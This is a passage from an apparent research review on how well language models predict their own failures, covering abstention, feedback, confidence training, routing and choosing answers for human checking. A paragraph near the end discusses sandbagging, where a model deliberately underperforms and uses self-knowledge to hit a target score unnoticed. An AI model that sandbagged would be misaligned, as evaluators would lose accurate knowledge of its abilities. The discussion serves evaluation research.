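| Claude | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Gemini | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 30B | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 29.3 |
| Llama 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

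Considering effort instead of confidence clearly helped Claude, helped DeepSeek slightly, and made little difference to the others, though Llama did slightly worse. So the advantage of effort over confidence is much less general before a task than after it.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also score the decisions to decline with F1, which combines the share of declined questions that the model would have failed with the share of its would-be failures that it declined. This measure can reward a model simply for declining more. Claude failed 71.8% of the questions when it had to answer, so declining every question would have given it an F1 of about 0.84, higher than any model's actual score.

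Considering effort rather than confidence still helped Claude pick out more of its likely failures, although an outside model might have picked out the same ones. If Claude's answers stayed as accurate as when it had to answer, the reported figures imply that it declined about 43% of the questions it would have failed and 6% of those it would have got right after considering effort, compared with about 33% and 8% after considering confidence. Gemini and the open models also gave more informative ratings before the task when they considered effort or ability, but they rarely acted on those ratings by declining.

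Ratings of a whole kind of task can be much less reliable. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) asked four models to predict outcomes, such as whether a patient has diabetes, without labeled examples. Before each of 31 problems, the models read a description and rated their skill on a scale from 1 to 5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by predicting their own AUROC.

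Ren and colleagues found no correlation between self-rated skill and performance for the three smaller models, though with only 31 problems they could have missed a modest one. GPT-4o's self-ratings correlated somewhat with its performance, but the spread of its predictions, which requires no self-report, was a better guide. GPT-4o tended to predict well when it assigned very different probabilities to different people, and this spread accounted for 60.5% of the variation in its performance across problems.

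Across problems, the AUROCs of GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B correlated at about 0.70, so ratings based only on which problems suit language models in general would have matched each model's own skill fairly well. Asking these models about their skill did not elicit even that general information, so a lack of information about themselves does not fully explain their failure.

### Feedback within the prompt

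A model that has just seen its own failures no longer has to rely on training text about people or AI. To test whether models use such feedback, Barkan and colleagues offered each one nine programming contracts in a row. A success earned $1, a failure cost $1, and declining cost nothing. Earlier contracts stayed in the prompt, along with the outcomes of those the model had accepted. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. They ran 512 sequences.

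Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious, accepting only about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. But its AUROC did not improve, so it got no better at predicting which tasks it would fail. GPT-4.1's AUROC improved slightly, but it kept accepting nearly as many contracts and made almost no profit.

It may seem odd that profits can rise without better predictions. Since the model can solve half the tasks, its expected profit per contract is

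0.5 × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted).

Suppose a model accepts 98% of the tasks it can solve and 90% of those it can't, and earns 4 cents per contract. If it required a higher probability of success before accepting, those shares might fall to 70% and 40%, and it would earn 15 cents. Both pairs of acceptance rates fit the same AUROC of about 0.71, because the model has only stopped accepting tasks it was already less confident about.

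Feedback made Sonnet's estimates more realistic on average, which required information about its own results. But a self-referential difficulty rating should also be higher for the particular tasks the model fails, and the feedback did little to help Sonnet identify those tasks. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 showed much the same pattern, with large gains in profit and only slight gains in AUROC.

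This test made it hard for feedback to improve the ranking of tasks. Eight earlier outcomes give a model a rough estimate of how often it fails, with a standard error of about 18 percentage points, but little information about which kinds of programming task it gets wrong. A longer record might help more. The models also had no reasoning budget, so they could not work through what their earlier failures had in common.

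A model partway through a long task also gets feedback from error messages and the results of its own changes. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked for a probability of success after each action. They allowed up to 70 actions per task and let four of the model configurations reason.

Most of the predictions did not improve, contrary to the researchers' expectations. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The final AUROC, measured after the model had submitted its solution, was significantly higher than the AUROC after the first action for only four of the ten models. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which raised their AUROC at first. They then slowly gained confidence on tasks they went on to fail,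 which lowered it again. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

Even when a record of results helps a model make predictions, the record need not be the model's own. Blandfort and Pawar showed models their measured results on some parts of a test and had them predict the rest. The models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their actual results, compared with 0.28 when Claude Sonnet 4 made the predictions from the same records. Models also predicted their own behavior no better from their own record than from another model's.

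### Training on the model's own outcomes

Training can give a model far more feedback than a prompt can hold. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state, at every step of a task, the probability that it would eventually succeed. The tasks came from text-based simulations, including ALFWorld, where the model carries out household chores. Hathidara added a reward for accurate confidence:

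reward = 1 − (c − Y)²,

where c is the stated probability and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is

1 − p × (1 − p) − (c − p)²,

which is highest when c equals p. A model with a 20% chance of success gets 0.84 on average if it states 20%, and 0.75 if it states 50%. This reward depends only on the model's own outcomes, so it favors human standards of difficulty only where they help to predict those outcomes.

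Hathidara had the model make six attempts at each training task in ALFWorld and tested four variants of the reward. Before training, the model's average confidence across all steps was 47.5%, although only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts. The model succeeded in 20.1% of attempts, but failed attempts contributed more steps. After training, its average confidence fell to between 8% and 16%. As in the contract experiment, much of this improvement came from learning how often it fails.

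But training also improved the model's ranking of tasks at the first step. Before training, its most likely first estimate was 50% on all 64 tasks in one check. Across sampled attempts, the first-step AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70 with the four rewards. A control that rewarded only task success and the correct format raised it only to 0.57, so the gain came from the feedback about confidence.

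Hathidara then separated information about the task from information about the particular attempt. When tasks were compared by average confidence over the first three steps, the untrained model already had an AUROC of 0.825. Training raised this to between 0.848 and 0.897, though only one of the four gains was statistically reliable. Training did not reliably improve the model's ability to tell which attempts at the same task would succeed. The model had mostly learned to recognize sooner which tasks it tends to fail.

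The same-task comparison was more favorable in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, where training raised the AUROC by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps. Human difficulty, shared model difficulty and the model's own failure rate on a game are the same for every attempt at that game, so none of them can explain this gain. The result shows some ability to predict how an attempt will go, which differs from knowing how hard the game is for the model.

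The ranking of tasks in ALFWorld is closer to a difficulty rating, but it could reflect a better general sense of difficulty. If some chores take more steps and most agents fail at them, training on Qwen's failures would teach the model to recognize those chores, which would also help it predict other agents' failures. Hathidara does not compare the model's ratings with human results or with another model's predictions, so this explanation remains possible. Xiao and colleagues found a slight advantage for predictors trained on many models' records, which suggests that much of what predictors learn from such feedback is general.

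Swapping the feedback would help distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could train one copy of Qwen on its own outcomes and another on a different model's outcomes on the same tasks, then have both predict Qwen's results on new tasks. If training mainly improves a general sense of difficulty, the two copies should do about equally well. If Qwen learns about its own weaknesses, the copy trained on Qwen's outcomes should do better, especially on tasks where the two models' results differ. That advantage would show that the feedback must be about Qwen, but not that Qwen has privileged access.

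Such a test would also have to measure success again after training. In ALFWorld, Qwen's success rate stayed at about 20%, but in TextWorld it rose from 14.6% to 26.2%, so ratings that matched its old record would have become too pessimistic. Blandfort and Pawar's training on models' own records made the models better at predicting results in the form used for training, but the improvement did not carry over broadly to other tests. For example, a model trained to predict its accuracy in whole subjects may still be unable to predict which of two questions it will get wrong.

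## What each view implies for trusting a model's account of its abilities

People usually ask a model how hard a task is because they need to decide whether to let the model attempt it, which model to use, which answers to check, or whether they can skip testing the model. These decisions require different information, so a rating that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

### Attempting a task or handing it over

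Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs 3, and handing the task over is worth 0. If the model's chance of success is p, an attempt is worth on average

p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is positive only when p is above 0.75. The table applies this to two invented tasks.

| Task | People who solve it | How often the model solves it | Average value of an attempt by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
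| Contest mathematics problem | 20% | 95% | +0.80 |
| Picture puzzle | 96% | 10% | −2.60 |

If the model rates difficulty by human standards, it declines the mathematics problem and attempts the puzzle, for an expected total of −2.60. If it rates difficulty by its own failures, it does the reverse, and its expected total is +0.80. A model that rates difficulty by what is hard for models in general also has an expected total of +0.80 if it is typical. If other models solve the mathematics problem only half the time, this model declines both tasks and gets 0.

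These two tasks are extreme. When people and the model have similar chances of success, all three rules lead to much the same decisions.

Handing a task over may also be worth more or less than 0, depending on who receives it. With the same payoffs, a person's expected score would be −2.20 on the mathematics problem and +0.84 on the puzzle. The best arrangement gives the problem to the model and the puzzle to the person, for an expected total of +1.64. The human-referenced rule does the opposite, for an expected total of −4.80. Dividing work between a model and a person therefore requires two difficulty ratings for each task, one for the model and one for the person.

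The decision also depends on the level of the model's estimates, not just their order. If a model solves a task 60% of the time but puts its chance at 80%, it will make an attempt worth −0.60 on average. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, the models accepted or declined contracts roughly rationally given their own estimates, but did badly mainly because they overestimated their chances of success.

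Models' estimates can be much more accurate than this. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, asked GPT-OSS-120B to estimate its chance of solving competition mathematics problems in a single attempt, and got 329 usable estimates. The model solved 97% of the 74 problems it gave a chance of 80% or more, and 22% of the 104 it gave a chance between 20% and 40%. With the payoffs above, it could have made a large net gain by acting on its own estimates.

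These estimates also seem to reflect more than human difficulty. They predicted the model's failures with an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.773 for the benchmark's difficulty labels on the same problems. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B also estimated GPT-OSS-120B's chances, on a slightly larger set, and reached 0.743 and 0.768. However, those two models may be worse at judging mathematics, and Yang and colleagues do not report how well GPT-OSS-120B predicts the other models' results. GPT-OSS-120B may also have begun solving some problems before estimating its chances, since in 72 cases it reached its length limit without giving an estimate.

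Yang and colleagues then used the estimates to decide when a direct attempt was enough. If the model put its chance of success at 70% or more, they kept its direct answer, and otherwise they had it check and correct its work. This solved 78.0% of 423 problems, using 45,000 tokens on average. Direct attempts alone solved 56.3% with 18,200 tokens, and having the model correct its work on every problem solved 78.5% with 47,600. Compared with correcting every time, using the estimates saved about 5% of the tokens and lost half a percentage point of accuracy. At most 30% of the problems had an estimate high enough to skip the correction, so the rule could save few tokens even if the estimates predicted failure well.

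### Choosing which model gets a task

Choosing between models, or routing, requires comparing their chances of success on the same task. Lugoloobi and colleagues did this with their probes of models' activations. For each model i, a probe estimates the chance p_i that the model will solve the problem, and the router chooses the model with the largest value of

p_i − λ × c_i,

where c_i is the model's average cost, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much weight to give to saving money. Suppose λ is 0.2, a cheap model has a cost of 0 and an 80% chance of success, and an expensive one has a cost of 1 and a 95% chance. The cheap model scores 0.80 and the expensive one 0.75, so the cheap one gets the task. If the cheap model's chance were only 50%, the expensive one would get it.

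Their router had five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPT-OSS-20B at each of its three reasoning settings, and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On the MATH test problems, always using GPT-OSS-20B at the high setting got 92.0% right and cost $40.00. The router got 92.1% right for $12.56, about 70% less.

That saving is less impressive next to the medium setting, which got 91.4% right for $11.78 when used on every problem. Most of the saving comes from avoiding the high setting, and that can be done without a probe. With a larger λ, the router got 91.7% right for $10.35, which is only about 12% cheaper and 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the medium setting.

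On AIME 2025, the router matched the high setting's accuracy of 93.3%, which is 28 correct answers on a test of only 30 problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the router cost 37% less, but the prices they give, $1.15 and $1.75, work out to 34%. The result also depends on λ. The router matched the high setting with a λ of 0.10 on MATH and 0.04 on AIME, and at 0.08 it solved two fewer AIME problems. Someone who had to fix λ in advance could easily miss the reported saving. On GSM8K, where all the options did well, the router was no better than always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

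This method requires training a separate probe for each model or setting. For MATH, each probe required collecting five answers to each of 6,000 training problems. The method also requires access to the models' activations, which companies that sell closed models don't usually provide. These results show how useful information about a model's own failures can be, but they don't show that asking the models for ratings would provide the same benefit.

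Stated ratings could replace the probes only if they reflected each model's own chance of success and different models used the same scale. Suppose model A solves a task 60% of the time but rates its chance of success at 80%, while model B solves it 75% of the time and rates its chance at 75%. The router would choose A, even if each model ranked its own tasks perfectly. Ratings based on human standards would be even less useful, because every model would give nearly the same rating to the same task.

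### Why knowing what is hard for models isn't enough to choose one

A general sense of which tasks are hard for models can be enough for a model to decide when to abstain. If nearly every model fails a task, a typical model should decline it, even if it knows nothing specific about its own abilities. Choosing between models, however, depends on how much better one would do than another.

The Rasch model shows the difference. The table gives the chances of success of two models with abilities of 0 and 2.

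| Task difficulty | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gain from using the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 4 points |

The hardest task's difficulty is enough to show that both models should decline it. But the stronger model helps no more on that task than on the easiest one. The gain is largest when the task's difficulty lies halfway between the two models' abilities, so a router that sends the hardest tasks to the best model spends money for little gain. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) uses the term *difficulty-aware routing* for choosing models by a query's difficulty. This approach therefore also requires information about each model's ability.

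In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in the results of 26 models. When only a fifth of the queries could go to the stronger of two models, sending those between the 60th and 80th percentiles of difficulty gave accuracy 6.3 percentage points higher than sending the hardest fifth. They also tested six commercial routers in 14 settings. None did better than choosing at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 at the same average cost, and one did 10.5 points worse. The routers' choices were at most weakly related to how hard the queries were for models. A router they built to send harder queries to the stronger model didn't beat random choice either. They attribute this to the two models being so well chosen that there was little left to gain.

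The Rasch model also assumes that a stronger model is more likely to succeed on every task. In practice, a weaker model sometimes solves a task that a stronger one fails, and a rating of what is hard for models in general cannot identify those tasks. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much this matters by comparing 21 routing methods with a perfect chooser, which picks a successful model whenever there is one. Across five benchmarks, the best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points less accurate than the perfect chooser.

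Luck explains part of such a gap, because when several models answer a question, one may happen to get it right. But when Lu and colleagues replaced single answers with the majority result of ten on one benchmark, about 93% of the gap remained. The routers had mostly learned which models are strong overall, and kept choosing them even on questions that only a few weaker models could answer.

Knowing which model will fail a particular task would therefore be very useful, but the evidence for this kind of knowledge is the weakest. Ashuach and colleagues found that models' activations barely indicated which of two models would fail a question when only one did. Lu and colleagues suggest letting a model start on the task and using part of its answer to predict failure, since the answer may reveal problems that the question does not. This would waste some compute on attempts that the router discards.

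An accurate low estimate of success is a good reason to try another method, but it may not show which method is worth the extra compute. Yang and colleagues also ran two group methods on each problem, which used more compute because several copies of GPT-OSS-120B worked together. Among the 104 problems to which the model gave a 20% to 40% chance of success, self-correction was the successful method that used the least compute on 40%, one of the group methods was on 24%, and no method worked on 13.5%. The direct attempt succeeded on the rest.

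### Deciding which answers a person checks

Ratings are more useful for deciding which answers to check, because they only need to be in roughly the right order. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and someone has time to check 200 answers. The table shows how many mistakes they would find by checking the answers to the 200 questions rated hardest. It assumes that the ratings of solved and failed questions follow bell curves of equal width.

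| AUROC of the ratings | Mistakes found in 200 checks |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 20 |
| 0.56 | 26 |
| 0.67 | 38 |
| 0.88 | 72 |

With an AUROC of 0.56, the average in Li and colleagues' study, a checker finds six more mistakes than by checking at random. This takes almost no extra work, so it is worth doing, but the checker still misses 74 mistakes. With GPT-5's 0.67, the checker finds nearly twice as many. Yang and colleagues got about 0.88 by showing GPT-OSS-120B its final answer to each mathematics problem and asking how likely it was to be right. A checker can always ask for such an estimate, because the model has already answered.

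High accuracy in one subject doesn't guarantee it in another. GPT-OSS-120B's estimates had AUROCs of only 0.58 and 0.61 on two sets of biology questions. Gemma-4-31B did worse than GPT-OSS-120B on mathematics, at 0.80, but better on the biology questions, at 0.86 and 0.73.

Which mistakes a checker misses depends on whose difficulty the ratings reflect. Ratings based on human difficulty direct the checker to questions that people find hard, which may also be the ones where the checker is slowest and least reliable. Mistakes on questions that people find easy then go unchecked, although a person could often spot them at a glance. Ratings of what is hard for models in general help the checker find common weaknesses but not those specific to the model, and a different model could provide such ratings equally well. Ratings based on the model's own failures are the best guide to what to check,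 but only for mistakes the model can anticipate or recognise.

Checking only the answers to questions rated hard would be unwise. In *Wrong and More Confident*, irrelevant passages did the most damage on problems that the models rated easy. A person with time for 200 checks could spend 140 on the answers to the questions rated hardest and 60 on a random sample of the rest. If those 60 contain no mistakes, the error rate among the unchecked answers is probably below 5%.

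### Asking a model what it can do instead of testing it

A company considering a model for its accounts department might ask the model whether it can reconcile bank statements. This is the riskiest of the four uses, because nobody compares the answer with results.

If the model judges by human standards, it will probably say it can do tasks that people find routine, including some that it nearly always fails. If it describes AI in general, its answer may be years out of date or reflect exaggerated claims in its training text. Even a model with good information about itself would need to know the conditions it will work under to answer accurately. Claude Fable 5 solved far more of the ActiveVision puzzles with programming tools than without them, so the correct answer to "Can you solve these puzzles?" depends on whether it has those tools.

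Other models' test results may be a better guide to the model's abilities than its own account. They clearly were for accuracy by academic subject in Blandfort and Pawar's study. The company would learn more from published results for similar models on similar work, although those wouldn't show a weakness that only this model has.

A model's account can still help in planning tests. If it includes trouble with scanned documents, the company can test those first. Checking a reported weakness takes little work, whereas the company may lose a lot by relying on a strength the model doesn't have.

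Better self-knowledge would also have a disadvantage for testing. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut discuss *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately scores below its true ability. To hit a chosen score, the model has to predict which questions it can solve. Suppose it targets 40% by trying on 40% of the questions and deliberately failing the rest. If it gets a quarter of its genuine attempts wrong, it scores 30% instead. Barkan and colleagues expect the models they tested to undershoot by enough for evaluators to notice. A model with accurate self-referential estimates could avoid this mistake.

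### When human-referenced ratings are the right ones

A teacher who wants to order exercises from easy to hard needs to know what students find hard. A strong model that rated the exercises by its own failures would label nearly all of them easy, and its few high ratings might reflect ambiguous wording or a badly drawn diagram. Basing ratings more on the model's own failures would therefore make them less useful to this teacher.

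Ratings based on human standards can still be inaccurate. Li and colleagues' models agreed only weakly with students on average, and those in La Hadi and colleagues' study badly underestimated how hard fractions are. A teacher could use the ratings to put questions in an initial order, then correct it with past students' results, especially for short questions that invite a familiar mistake.

It also helps to tell the model who the students are, since an exercise that is hard for a twelve-year-old may be easy for an undergraduate.

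### What to measure before relying on ratings

Ratings can work well in one setting and badly in another, so users should test them on their own tasks, with the same instructions, tools and reasoning setting that the model will have in use. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes a router that was 78.7% accurate on the kind of questions it had learned from and 39.2% accurate on medical ones. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes also transferred unevenly. For GPT-OSS-20B at the high setting, a probe trained on MATH predicted failures on MATH with an AUROC of 0.86, but one trained on GSM8K reached only 0.66.

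The user should also run each task several times. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that labels based on a single answer can be systematically wrong when success varies by chance. If two models each solve a task 70% of the time, a single run of each will make one look better 42% of the time, even though they are equally good at the task.

Whether a model should attempt a task depends mainly on how often it solves tasks with the same rating. With the payoffs in the example, the model should attempt tasks it rates 3 out of 10 only if it solves more than 75% of them. Solving 85 out of 100 is fairly good evidence that it does, because the true rate is then probably between 77% and 91%. Solving 17 out of 20 is also 85%, but the true rate could easily be as low as 64%.

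The user should then check that the ratings work better than simpler methods. For routing, these include always using one mid-priced model and choosing at random between two good ones. For checking answers, the user could rank questions by topic or length, or ask a second model for ratings. If the second model's ratings predict the first model's failures just as well, the user can still rely on the ratings, but has no reason to treat the first model's account as special knowledge of itself.

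A user who wants to know whether the ratings are based on the model's own failures, and not just whether they predict those failures, also needs to know how people do on the same tasks. Fifty tasks that people nearly always solve and the model often fails would be more informative than several hundred that both solve or both fail. The distinction can matter even when the ratings work well today. If they predict failures only because people and the model currently struggle with the same tasks, a new version of the model could fail on different tasks while the ratings stay the same, which would make them useless. The user should therefore repeat the measurements whenever the model, its tools or its reasoning setting changes.
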